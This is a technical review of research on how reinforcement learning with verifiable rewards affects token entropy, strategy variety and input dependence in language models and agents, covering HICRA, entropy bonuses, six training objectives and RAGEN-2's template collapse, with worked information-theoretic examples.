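The phases do not appear in every model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct and the two vision-language models largely skipped the first phase, perhaps because they could already do the routine steps. Llama-3.1-8B-Base went through the first phase but never moved on to new planning phrases, and its accuracy stagnated and eventually declined. The researchers suspect that the early focus on procedure had already removed some of the model's reasoning strategies. If so, falling token entropy did accompany a harmful narrowing in that model.

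The team also had OpenAI's GPT-4o identify the main reason for each failed solution. Across the models, planning and strategy errors fell more than other errors. This is evidence that the models planned better, but not that their plans became more varied, because a model can plan better by always choosing the same good plan. In Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the other errors did not fall at all, which fits poorly with the claim that training first makes a model reliable at routine steps.

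### The MiMo-VL-7B run

The measures differed most sharply in Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B, which works with images as well as text. Wang, Xu and colleagues trained it with GRPO and with their own variant, HICRA (hierarchy-aware credit assignment). Token entropy collapsed in both runs. Pass@8 on the training problems soon levelled off and could not distinguish the two methods. Strategic-gram entropy remained high in both runs and was consistently higher under HICRA, which also reached higher final accuracy. HICRA scored 80.7% on MathVista, an image-based mathematics benchmark, compared with 73.7% for GRPO, and led by 2.2 to 6.1 points on three other benchmarks.

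Pass@8 stopped being informative because it saturated. A model that solves a problem on half of its attempts has a 99.6% chance of solving it at least once in eight, so neither further improvement nor a change in the variety of its solutions affects the score much. The paper's project page also describes this saturation and argues that exploration continues as long as strategic-gram entropy stays high.

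HICRA's higher strategic-gram entropy is weaker support for that argument than it first appears, because HICRA uses the list of planning phrases during training. It replaces the advantage A of each planning token with

A′ = A + α|A|,

where α is 0.2, and leaves execution tokens alone. Planning tokens therefore get 20% more credit in a successful answer and 20% less blame in a failed one.

Suppose half the answers in a group are correct, so that the advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. HICRA changes these to 0.6 and −0.4 for planning tokens. A planning phrase that appears equally often in correct and incorrect answers then has an average advantage of 0.1, compared with zero under GRPO. HICRA thus encourages the model to write phrases on the list even when they make no difference to success. The higher entropy may reflect better exploration, but it may also reflect this direct push towards the phrases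 that the measure counts.

The link between strategic-gram entropy and the benefit of HICRA also did not hold for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Strategic-gram entropy moved in opposite directions under GRPO and HICRA, and HICRA had no consistent advantage, scoring higher than GRPO on four text benchmarks and lower on two, with no gap larger than 2.1 points. Wang, Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak procedural skills, since a model gains little from a more ambitious plan that it cannot carry out.

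### Pushing token entropy up

If token entropy tracks useful exploration, keeping it high should help. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Base by adding a token-entropy bonus to GRPO. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.5 | 16.3 | 16.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 | 11.4 | 9.3 |
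| MATH500 | 55.6 | 77.6 | 57.4 |
| AMC 2023 | 46.9 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| Minerva | 30.9 | 36.8 | 33.1 |
| Olympiad | 25.9 | 41.9 | 40.6 |

The bonus wiped out nearly all of the improvement on MATH500, leaving accuracy at 57.4% against 77.6% for GRPO alone. The difference was much smaller on the other five benchmarks, where average accuracy was 29.9% with the bonus and 30.6% without it, and the model with the bonus did better on AMC 2023. A general loss of reasoning ability should have lowered scores on the harder tests as well. The scoring accepted only answers in a required format, so a formatting problem could explain part of the MATH500 result, although the paper does not report one.

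The baseline also had some protection against falling entropy, because the team's GRPO runs use a raised upper clipping limit by default. Jin and colleagues found that raising this limit can increase final entropy substantially. The experiment therefore compares GRPO with a raised limit to the same method with a bonus added.

The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on its strength and form. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, saw entropy collapse under ordinary GRPO, but when they added a term that maximizes entropy, training became unstable, with what they call an "entropy explosion". The conditional bonus that Jin and colleagues used left average accuracy almost unchanged. These experiments show that higher token entropy does not by itself improve reasoning, though they do not show that it generally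 causes large losses.

A bonus might be wasteful partly because it also rewards uncertainty where the model isn't making a strategic choice. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared planning tokens with the 30% of tokens that had the highest entropy. Most planning tokens were in this group, but they made up less than half of it. Many of the others may have involved choices of phrasing or calculation that didn't change the overall approach.

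This is a good reason not to treat every high-entropy token as a strategic choice, but the asymmetry arises partly because planning tokens are rare, and any rare kind of token would give a similar result. If planning tokens were 3% of the text and all of them had high entropy, they would still make up only a tenth of the top 30% of tokens by entropy. The comparison is also limited by the list of phrases, because a real choice of method counts as execution if the model makes it without using a listed phrase.

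### Longer solutions and pooled problems

The central inference is that rising strategic-gram entropy means the model is adding new strategies to its repertoire. To judge narrowing, we need to know whether the model solves any one problem in more ways. Strategic-gram entropy can rise without that happening, for at least two reasons.

The first is length, because a longer solution can contain more kinds of phrase. Suppose a model gives the same solution, word for word, every time it sees a problem, and this solution contains one "so" and one "therefore". Its strategic-gram entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. After training, the model adds a check at the end, with one "wait" and one "to verify", and repeats this longer solution word for word every time. The entropy has doubled to ln 4, or 1.39 nats, although there is still only one solution.

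Something similar could easily happen in RLVR, where solutions often grow longer as models learn to check their work. Wang, Xu and colleagues report a strong correlation between strategic-gram entropy and solution length, and interpret it to mean that better strategies produce longer solutions. The correlation could equally arise because longer solutions contain a wider mix of stock phrases. Both explanations could be true, since a model that learns to check its answers has improved its strategy, even if it checks every answer in the same way.

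The second reason is pooling. The paper defines the entropy over the frequencies of planning phrases and does not describe a separate calculation for each problem. If X is the problem and G is a planning phrase drawn from the combined text, then

H(G) = H(G|X) + I(G;X).

H(G|X) is the average entropy within a problem, and the mutual information I(G;X) measures how strongly the choice of phrase depends on the problem. H(G) can rise because the model has learned to match its approach to the problem, even if it uses fewer approaches to each problem.

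Suppose a model uses four planning phrases on four problems. Before training, it uses the first phrase 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time on every problem. The entropy is 0.94 nats, both within each problem and overall. After training, it always uses the same phrase on a given problem, and each problem has a different phrase. The overall entropy has risen to 1.39 nats, but the entropy within each problem has fallen to zero. This may be excellent mathematics, since each problem gets the approach that suits it, but the model no longer varies its approach at any one prompt.

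Measuring semantic entropy separately for each question would avoid the pooling problem, but the result would still depend on how the responses are grouped. Cao and colleagues group them by final answer, so two correct solutions always count as the same, even if one uses geometry and the other algebra. As a model approaches perfect accuracy, its semantic entropy under this grouping must approach zero, however many methods it uses. Strategic-gram entropy, however, can rise over the same training run.

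### What the robustness check covers

In the paper's appendix, Wang, Xu and colleagues checked strategic-gram entropy by removing a random 30% of the phrases from the list and repeating the analysis for Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B-Base. The curves kept the same shape, so the result does not depend on having a complete list or on a handful of particular phrases.

This check cannot detect an effect of length or pooling, because either would affect the remaining 70% of phrases in the same way. For instance, if all the phrases were equally common, removing 30% of them would lower the entropy by 0.36 nats at every point in training, and it would still rise by the same amount. The appendix has no control for length or pooling.

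The flat conditional entropy is some evidence that the rise was not mainly due to longer solutions supplying more text to count. A larger sample usually contains more rare phrases, which raises an entropy estimated from frequencies, and this would probably have raised the conditional entropy too. But the flat conditional entropy does not rule out the other effect of length, in which a model adds the same new planning steps to every solution, and it does not address pooling.

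A better test would compare solutions to the same problem, using an equal number of planning phrases from each stage of training. Subtracting the average entropy within a single solution from the entropy across all solutions to that problem would leave only the differences between solutions. The result would be zero for the model that repeats itself word for word, however long its answer. This measure would still count "therefore" and "thus" as different, so a convincing test of strategic variety would also need to group whole solutions by method.

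## Six training objectives compared on entropy and correct solution strategies

In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu and colleagues grouped whole solutions to each problem by core strategy and compared the variety of strategies before and after training. This shows whether a model solves a single problem in several ways, which counting planning phrases can't establish. They trained two models with six RLVR objectives, which also let them check whether higher token entropy went with more strategies. The objective that left almost no token entropy kept the fewest strategies, but among the other five, token entropy predicted the variety of strategies poorly.

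### The models and the objectives

The models were Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each run went once through the same 8,000 problems and sampled eight answers per problem, and the reward depended only on the final boxed answer. All runs used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Each model was trained only once with each objective, so the variation between runs is unknown.

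GRPO served as the baseline. DAPO combines several changes to GRPO, including the raised upper clipping limit. KL-Cov restrains the few token updates that would lower entropy most, while the related Clip-Cov blocks them.

The other two objectives use entropy more directly. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to high-entropy tokens and adds a signal that keeps the model learning when all eight answers earn the same reward. Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025) had seen rising entropy accompany a breakdown in training, so *GTPO* instead penalizes outputs with high average token entropy.

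To measure strategies, Yu and colleagues sampled solutions to the same 200 problems from the base model and from the model at four later points in each run. They used a model to check whether the reasoning behind each correct answer was valid, then counted valid solutions with the same core strategy as one solution mode. The grouping passed an independent human audit, but the paper doesn't report how often the auditors agreed with it.

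### Four sources of sequence entropy

Let R be 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the probability of a correct answer. The output determines R, so the identity that separated meaning from wording also works for R:

H(Y|x) = H(R|x) + p H(Y|R=1,x) + (1−p) H(Y|R=0,x).

The term H(R|x) is the uncertainty about success, −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p). It is largest when the model is right half the time and zero when it is always right or always wrong.

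If Z is the strategy of a correct solution, the same step splits the entropy of correct outputs:

H(Y|R=1,x) = H(Z|R=1,x) + H(Y|Z,R=1,x).

Substituting this into the previous equation gives

H(Y|x) = H(R|x) + (1−p) H(Y|R=0,x) + p H(Z|R=1,x) + p H(Y|Z,R=1,x).

The terms are, in order, uncertainty about success, variety among failures, variety of correct strategies, and variety of wording within a strategy. This version assumes every correct answer comes from valid reasoning. Yu and colleagues also allow for correct answers reached by luck or flawed reasoning, which adds terms for uncertainty about validity and for the variety of flawed solutions.

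The table shows three ways total entropy can fall by the same amount. The middle columns give the entropy of each part in nats, before weighting by how often the model succeeds or fails.

| | Success rate | Failures | Correct strategies | Wording within a strategy | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 5.20 | 1.39 | 3.00 | 5.49 |
| Fewer errors | 90% | 5.20 | 1.39 | 3.00 | 4.79 |
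| Only one strategy left | 50% | 5.20 | 0 | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| More uniform wording | 50% | 5.20 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 4.79 |

The model starts with four equally likely correct strategies. In the first case it then makes fewer errors, and in the second it words its solutions more uniformly, but it keeps all four strategies in both. In the third case it loses three of them. Total entropy is 4.79 nats in all three cases, so this measure can't distinguish learning from narrowing.

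Yu and colleagues measured the variety of strategies, and token entropy separately for correct and incorrect outputs, but they did not estimate the entropy of wording within a strategy, which is also a term in this equation. We therefore can't tell from their results how much of an observed fall in entropy came from each of the four sources.

### Failed outputs had higher token entropy

Average token entropy has a simpler breakdown. If T₁ is the average for successful outputs and T₀ the average for failed ones, the overall average is

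p T₁ + (1−p) T₀.

If failed outputs have higher entropy than successful ones, a model's average entropy falls when it fails less often, even if the average within each group stays the same. For example, suppose successful outputs average 0.2 nats per token and failed ones 0.4. If the success rate rises from 40% to 80%, the overall average falls from 0.32 to 0.24.

Yu and colleagues found higher token entropy in failed outputs than in successful ones for all 12 trained models. But a model's successes come mostly from easier problems and its failures from harder ones, so the gap might reflect difficulty. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within each problem, using only problems with at least eight successes and eight failures, which left 40 to 57 problems per model. Failed outputs still had higher entropy for all 12 models, and the confidence intervals excluded equality for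 all but the two GTPO models.

This supports the idea that some of the entropy lost in training came from errors. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* reports that early in training, entropy fell most at tokens unrelated to the task, while garbled text, mixed languages and wrongly boxed answers became less common. Losing that variety is an improvement. However, the paired comparison doesn't cover problems that a model nearly always solves or nearly always fails, and a sound solution without a boxed answer counts as a failure.

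### Testing the covariance formula

Yu and colleagues also used the six runs at each size to test the covariance formula, which predicts the entropy change at a position from the tokens' probabilities and the changes in their logits. They applied it to 44 pairs of neighbouring checkpoints from the 11 runs that did not break down, and it correctly predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them.

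Entropy usually falls in these runs, so a rule that always predicted a fall might also have a high success rate. The match between the sizes of the predicted and observed changes is more convincing. The two had a correlation of 0.968 and lay close to the line of equality, with a median relative error of 12.7%.

The prediction uses the logit changes that training had already produced between the two checkpoints. The test therefore confirms that the formula is a good approximation for changes of this size, but it doesn't show that someone could forecast the change from rewards alone. Earlier, Jin and colleagues found only weak correlations in their runs. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found a weak rank correlation, between 0.04 and 0.08 for three models, when they compared the covariance estimate with the entropy changes of individual tokens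 during GRPO training. They attribute this to the estimate's assumption that entropy is uniform across the questions in a batch. Their own estimate, which accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position, reached 0.61 to 0.72.

Yu and colleagues also examined which tokens contributed most to the positive covariance, the kind that lowers entropy. In failed outputs, the top 1% of tokens contributed between 70% and 93% of it, compared with 5% to 13% in successful outputs. These ranges exclude the failed Clip-Cov run and the GTPO models, where ties put more than half of the tokens from failed outputs in the "top 1%". The percentages measure how concentrated the covariance is within each group, not which group had more of it. The base models already showed the same contrast, but it was weaker.

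### Where entropy and strategies agreed and disagreed

Mode retention is the effective number of correct strategies after training, divided by the effective number in the base model. The table shows mode retention alongside two measures of accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Greedy accuracy is based on one answer per problem, which the model generates by always choosing the most likely token. All figures are percentages.

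| Objective | 3B: greedy | 3B: pass@64 | 3B: retention | 7B: greedy | 7B: pass@64 | 7B: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | not reported | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
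| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

Token entropy and retention both indicate that GTPO narrowed the model. Its token entropy fell close to zero early in training, and it had the lowest retention and the lowest pass@64 at both sizes. Its greedy accuracy stayed close to GRPO's, which is unsurprising because producing a single best answer doesn't require variety.

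Even so, GTPO's outputs were not all the same. The 3B model solved 61.0% of the problems with its greedy answer and 85.6% at least once in 64 attempts. This would be impossible if every attempt repeated the greedy answer. Small amounts of entropy per token can add up over a long solution.

GTPO's very low entropy may not be typical of the method. Simoni and colleagues wanted to avoid both extremes of entropy, and warn that too little makes a model overconfident and stalls its progress. In their experiments, GTPO had a higher pass@64 than GRPO in 11 of 12 comparisons on competition problems outside the training data. They used different training data from Yu and colleagues and tested a Llama model as well as a Qwen one, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. But the poor pass@64 in Yu and colleagues' runs can't be treated as a fixed property of GTPO.

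At 3B, token entropy and strategy retention rank Clip-Cov and KL-Cov in opposite orders. Clip-Cov finished with some of the lowest token entropy, but it had the second-highest retention, at 96.0%, and the highest average greedy accuracy on five benchmarks, at 27.75%. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training, but its retention was slightly lower and its average accuracy was 23.35%.

Clip-Cov is meant to preserve entropy, so its low final value here is a little odd. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes another training run in which entropy under Clip-Cov fell only from about 0.73 to 0.64. As with clipping limits, runs that use the same method can end with different amounts of entropy.

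The accuracy rankings are less reliable than they appear because a few problems in a small benchmark can change them. At 7B, KL-Cov's five-benchmark average was 2.28 points above DAPO's. KL-Cov solved five more of the 40 problems in AMC 2023 than DAPO did, which alone adds 2.5 points to the average. The lack of a stable relation between entropy and accuracy could therefore be partly due to noise, although GTPO's respectable scores on MATH500 are harder to dismiss as noise.

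The 7B Clip-Cov run broke down between steps 3,600 and 4,000. Its MATH500 accuracy fell to 0.2%, its answers ran on until they reached the length limit, and the share with a boxed answer dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%. The table uses the checkpoint from step 3,600. The paper gives that checkpoint's accuracy as 72.8% in its results table but 60.8% in its account of the failure, and doesn't explain the difference. Yu and colleagues conclude that entropy should be interpreted alongside output length, the spread of rewards and whether the model finishes its answers.

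### What the retention figures leave open

The narrowing may be more than mild even though retention was between 83.7% and 99.9%, because the effective number of strategies can never fall below 1. If the base model had an effective 1.2 strategies per problem, total collapse to a single strategy would still leave retention at 83.3%.

A clearer measure would be the fraction of the variety beyond one strategy that remains after training. If the base model has N₀ effective strategies and the trained model has N, this fraction is (N − 1)/(N₀ − 1). The table applies it to the retention figures for GTPO at 3B and GRPO at 7B, under different assumptions about the base model.

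| Effective strategies in the base model | Surviving variety at 83.7% retention (GTPO, 3B) | Surviving variety at 89.6% retention (GRPO, 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 69% |
| 2 | 67% | 79% |
| 4 | 78% | 86% |

The paper doesn't report the effective number of strategies in either base model, so we can't choose between these rows. GTPO could have kept most of the base model's variety or almost none of it.

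The paper defines retention for each problem but doesn't explain how the researchers combined the problems into one figure. If they averaged the retentions, the result could hide large losses. Suppose two-thirds of the problems had only one strategy to begin with, so their retention was 100%, and the remaining third went from two equally common strategies to one, so their retention was 50%. The average would be 83.3%, even though every problem that could lose variety had lost all of it. Gains on some problems can also cancel losses on others, so EP-GRPO could have lost variety on some problems despite its 99.9% retention.

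The number of correct samples also affects the measured number of strategies. The 7B base model was right much less often than its trained versions under greedy decoding, so it may have supplied fewer correct solutions to group. If a model uses two strategies equally often, two correct samples will share a strategy half the time, and the average effective number will be 1.5. With many correct samples, it will be close to 2. Comparing two correct samples from the base model with many from the trained one would therefore give a retention of about 133% even if nothing had changed. The paper doesn't say how many samples it used per problem or whether it equalized the number of correct ones, so the reported figures may understate the loss.

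Yu and colleagues conclude that all the reportable trained models lost some variety in their correct solutions. The consistent direction across 12 models is some evidence for this, but the size of the loss remains unclear. EP-GRPO's loss of 0.1% at 3B, measured in a single run, is too small to count as evidence of narrowing. EP-GRPO also had the highest retention at both sizes, but Song Yu and Li Li worked on both the method and the comparison, so an independent replication would be useful.

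### Retention and repeated attempts

If retained strategies are useful, models with higher retention should solve more problems in 64 attempts. The rank correlation between retention and pass@64 was 0.812 at 3B and 1.000 at 7B. These correlations are based on six models at 3B and five at 7B, because the paper reports no pass@64 for Clip-Cov at 7B.

GTPO has a much lower pass@64 than the rest and contributes a good deal to the 3B result. Without it, the correlation falls to 0.67 across five models, whose pass@64 scores differ by at most 2.4 points, or 12 problems out of 500. The perfect ordering at 7B is more impressive, but differences in the models' training objectives could affect both quantities. Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory.

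At 3B, retention fell under GRPO, Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and EP-GRPO, but all four scored slightly above the base model on pass@64. Yu and colleagues use "harmful collapse" only for a loss of strategies that comes with lower success over many attempts or weaker performance on unfamiliar problems. Judged by pass@64, only DAPO and GTPO meet this definition at 3B.

### A task with a known set of solutions

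Some of these uncertainties disappear when researchers can list every correct solution in advance. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement learning algorithm from which GRPO derives, and sampled 320 answers to each of 150 new puzzles. For each puzzle, they calculated the share of all valid solutions that appeared at least once.

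This share fell from 33.7% at step 50 to 11.1% at step 275, while the chance that a single answer was correct rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. The drop is much larger than the loss in the retention figures, but the two measures are not equivalent. Two different arithmetic expressions may use what a person would call the same strategy, and a solution that appears once in 320 answers counts as much as one that appears a hundred times.

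Whether training appears to narrow the model also depends on the starting point. The untrained base model found only 9.7% of the solutions, because fewer than 3% of its outputs had a valid format. Training slightly increased the variety of solutions found relative to the base model, even though it removed two-thirds of the variety present at step 50. Retention relative to a base model could hide a loss in the same way if training first teaches the model to format its solutions correctly and then reduces their variety.

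Zhou and Li also measured how much less likely each token in a fixed set of solutions became over the course of training. The average change per token was 16 times as large before the first arithmetic operation as after it. The trained model could still carry out many of the missing solutions but seldom started them. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operator of a solution type that the model rarely chose, its rate of completing that type rose from 1.8% to 21.2%.

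## Agents whose entropy stayed stable while their reasoning became a template

Having several strategies for each problem helps a model little if it uses the same ones for every problem. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in agents, which are models that act over several turns. At each turn the agent reads the current state of its task, writes reasoning and chooses an action. The paper uses the term "template collapse" for reasoning that still varies between samples but hardly depends on the input. For example, an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles might have dozens of ways to write "I should move the box towards the target and avoid the walls", none of which mentions where the box is.

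### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Let X be the prompt and Z the reasoning that the model writes in response. The identity that separated the two sources of variety in planning phrases also holds for whole pieces of reasoning:

H(Z) = H(Z|X) + I(X;Z).

H(Z|X) is the sequence entropy at a fixed prompt, averaged over prompts. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much information the reasoning contains about which prompt produced it. It is zero when the model's distribution over reasoning is the same for every prompt.

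In the examples below, there are four equally likely prompts, and each model chooses with equal probability among the responses it uses for a prompt. The last column gives the paper's name for each pattern.

| Model | H(Z\|X) | I(X;Z) | H(Z) | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four fresh responses to each prompt | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.77 | Diverse reasoning |
| The same four responses to every prompt | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | Template collapse |
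| One response to each prompt, all different | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 | Compressed reasoning |
| The same response to every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low-entropy collapse |

The first two models both have a within-prompt entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so no measure of variety at a fixed prompt can distinguish them. Pooling the responses across prompts doesn't solve the problem, because the second and third models have the same H(Z) even though one ignores its input and the other follows it exactly.

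Earlier studies of preference training measured a similar pair of quantities. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared 16 outputs for the same input, then compared single outputs from 500 different inputs. RLHF substantially reduced diversity within inputs relative to supervised fine-tuning, and reduced diversity across inputs on some metrics. The two can also move in opposite directions. *ORPO* (2024) reports that its preference-training method gave Microsoft's Phi-2 less diversity within inputs than a rival method, DPO, but more across them. However, diversity across inputs corresponds roughly to H(Z), which mixes randomness with dependence on the input, so isolating the mutual information requires a different calculation.

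### Estimating mutual information during training

To estimate it, Wang, Gui and colleagues compare the reasoning in a training batch with the prompts in the same batch. The standard setup has 8 prompts with 16 attempts at each, which gives 128 reasoning traces. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take one trace and compute its log-probability given the prompt that produced it.
2. Compute the log-probability of the same trace given each of the other prompts. The model generates nothing new here. It only scores existing text.
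3. Average the trace's probabilities over all the prompts in the batch, and take the logarithm. This approximates how likely the trace is when the prompt is unknown.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from that of step 1, divide by the number of tokens, and average over all traces.

Suppose a trace of 100 tokens has a log-probability of −50 given its own prompt and −80 given each of the other seven prompts. The log of the average probability is about −50 − ln 8, or −52.08, so the difference is 2.08 nats for the whole trace and 0.021 nats per token. If the log-probability is −50 given each of the eight prompts, the difference is zero.

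The average in step 3 includes the trace's own prompt, so the difference for a whole trace cannot exceed ln 8. The estimate therefore can't exceed the value for telling eight prompts apart, even if the model could distinguish many more. Dividing by length also lowers the maximum for longer traces. The paper's main continuous measure rescales the difference by a running standard deviation to make it steadier during training.

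A simpler version, retrieval accuracy, is the share of traces that are more probable given their own prompt than given any other in the batch. Complete template collapse would reduce it to chance, or 12.5% with eight prompts.

Both versions detect any sign of the input in the reasoning, even a superficial one. In the number puzzle Countdown, reasoning that opens with "I need to make 24 from 1, 5, 6 and 7" identifies its puzzle even if the rest is boilerplate. After the first turn, X also includes the agent's own earlier reasoning and actions, so later reasoning could match its context by repeating a phrase from it. Versions of the measure that use only the first turn avoid this second problem.

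### What happened in the agents

The main experiments used four tasks. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get them permanently stuck. In FrozenLake, it crosses a slippery grid with holes. The other two were Countdown and MetaMathQA, a set of mathematics questions on which the agent could retry for a smaller reward. Further experiments covered web search, online shopping and programming. Most runs trained Qwen2.5-3B, and others used Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a Llama model and a vision-language model. Training used PPO, GRPO or one of two GRPO variants for up to 400 rounds.

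In the ordinary training run that the paper plots, retrieval accuracy fell early, before the success rate did, while within-prompt entropy stayed high. This is the pattern the measure should detect, and its early drop could make it a useful warning.

The abstract describes entropy as stable under template collapse, but entropy "spikes" in the paper's description of this run. Watching for sudden rises might therefore have caught the failure, although watching for low entropy would have missed it. The claim that entropy cannot reveal template collapse holds for the level of entropy in the four-prompt example, but it is too strong for the change in entropy over this run.

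Wang, Gui and colleagues also found that reasoning became shorter in all eight settings where they tracked its length, and they interpret this as a behavioural sign of template collapse. But one of the eight was Sokoban with a remedy that largely preserved mutual information. Shorter reasoning is therefore weak evidence of a template, since a competent agent may also have less to write.

### How well mutual information predicted success

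The remedy is a filter that restricts training to the prompts whose attempts vary most in reward. The team ran experiments with different strengths of filter, entropy bonus and KL penalty, then correlated each measure with the task success rate across runs. The best measure of mutual information had a Spearman correlation of +0.39, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

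These figures favour mutual information, but 0.39 is a modest correlation, and it comes from the best of several versions. The paper's text doesn't give the number of runs. With 20 runs, a correlation would need to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level. The filter could also raise success and mutual information separately, which would produce a correlation even if neither affected the other.

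A separate comparison of filters on Sokoban shows how far the two can diverge. The table gives selected results. Retrieval accuracy and entropy are from the point in training when the success rate was highest, and a run counts as collapsed if its success rate ever fell below 1%.

| Prompts kept for training | Best success rate | Retrieval accuracy | Entropy | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | 2.76 | Yes |
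| Those supplying 90% of the total reward variance | 38% | 84% | 1.64 | No |
| The half with the highest reward variance | 44% | 89% | 1.47 | No |
| Those with at least 20% of the highest reward variance | 45% | 36% | 3.01 | No |
| A selection based on response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 | Yes |

The first three rows fit the paper's account well. Filtering raised both success and retrieval accuracy while entropy fell, so lower entropy went with better reasoning here. The last two rows contradict the account, because the most successful agent had the lowest retrieval accuracy of all the configurations compared and the least successful had the highest. Across all 12 distinct configurations, the rank correlation with best success rate is about −0.16 for retrieval accuracy and about −0.04 for entropy.

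Twelve configurations are too few to show that mutual information is useless, and the results are noisy. Across the paper's comparisons, the best success rate with filtering for the same model and task was 23.6%, 28.9% and 38%, which may reflect different settings or ordinary variation between runs. But mutual information need not predict success, because an agent can respond closely to its input and still be wrong, and a simple routine that suits most inputs may work quite well.

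### Low reward variance as a possible cause

Wang, Gui and colleagues attribute template collapse to a weak training signal. If all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail and receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no direction for the update. More generally, the expected task gradient g for a prompt x satisfies

‖g(x)‖ ≤ √Var(R|x) · √E[‖s‖²],

where R is the reward and s is the gradient of the log-probability of an attempt. This follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If the variance of the rewards falls to a hundredth of its value, the upper limit on the task gradient falls to a tenth.

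The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the rewards, so they keep updating the model even when a prompt's rewards barely vary. When the team sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from these regularization terms stayed flat. Regularization therefore makes up a larger share of the update on low-variance prompts. The paper argues that its effect doesn't depend on the input and gradually erases the differences in the model's reasoning from one prompt to another.

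The four-prompt example shows how an entropy bonus could turn a model's reasoning into a template. Suppose the model starts with one distinct response to each prompt, and the bonus rewards it for spreading probability over more responses. The easiest way to do that may be to use all four existing responses on every prompt. H(Z|X) then rises from 0 to 1.39 nats, which is the bonus's intended effect. H(Z) stays at 1.39, and mutual information falls from 1.39 to 0, so the responses no longer depend on the prompt.

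The argument is less convincing for the KL penalty, because that penalty pulls the model towards its starting point, and the starting model's reasoning depends on the prompt. The paper proves that a model close enough to its starting point on every prompt must keep a similar amount of mutual information. In an appendix, runs with KL or entropy regularization also kept mutual information steady, as the filter did. In the main series of experiments, changing the strength of either term mostly moved entropy and had little effect on mutual information. If regularization were the main reason the reasoning stopped depending on the input, weakening it should have noticeably raised mutual information.

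The evidence about reward variance is stronger. In one experiment, the team divided the Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each. From the highest-variance quarter to the lowest, the measure of mutual information was 0.95, 0.93, 0.81 and 0.73, and the success rates were 21.1%, 19.5%, 10.7% and 11.0%. Entropy fell and then rose, at 2.02, 1.53, 1.41 and 1.87. Training on prompts with little variation in reward therefore seems to reduce the model's dependence on its input. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of regularization from the effect of having almost nothing to learn from, and prompts with different reward variance probably also differ in difficulty.

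Training on one prompt can also reduce the variety of a model's answers to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different answers that models gave to questions they had not yet solved. Models trained with reinforcement learning gave fewer than the base model, even though none of their answers to those questions had been correct. The paper attributes this to models learning to give less varied answers to solved questions and then doing the same on unsolved ones. Unlike in template collapse, variety within a prompt falls, but in both cases updates for some prompts change the model's responses to others.

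### When sameness across prompts is a fault in a character

None of these experiments measured character, but the same identity applies to it. Let C be the character that seems to be speaking, and suppose a fixed rule determines C from the text. Then

H(C) = H(C|X) + I(X;C).

If a model always speaks in one voice, all three terms are zero. The corresponding pattern in reasoning is the worst in the table, but a single voice is close to the steadiness that developers want in a default character. The model's answers should still depend on the question, so I(X;Z) should be high while I(X;C) stays low.

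Low mutual information between prompt and character is a sign of stability on ordinary questions but of narrowing when the prompts assign roles. With 16 equally likely roles, I(X;C) is ln 16, or 2.77 nats, if the model plays each one distinctly and consistently, and zero if it gives them all the same polite consultant's voice. H(C|X) is zero in both cases. In situations between ordinary questions and role-play, a good assistant might reasonably be gentler with a grieving user than with someone debugging code, and how much its manner should vary is a matter of judgement.

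The estimate from *RAGEN-2* could not answer the question by itself, because it uses the whole text. The consultant might mention ships when playing a sailor and patients when playing a nurse, and those words alone would make each response easy to match with its prompt. When a rule determines C from Z, I(X;C) cannot exceed I(X;Z). Reasoning or speech that does not depend on the prompt therefore cannot depend on the assigned character either, but text that depends strongly on the prompt may still all be in one voice.

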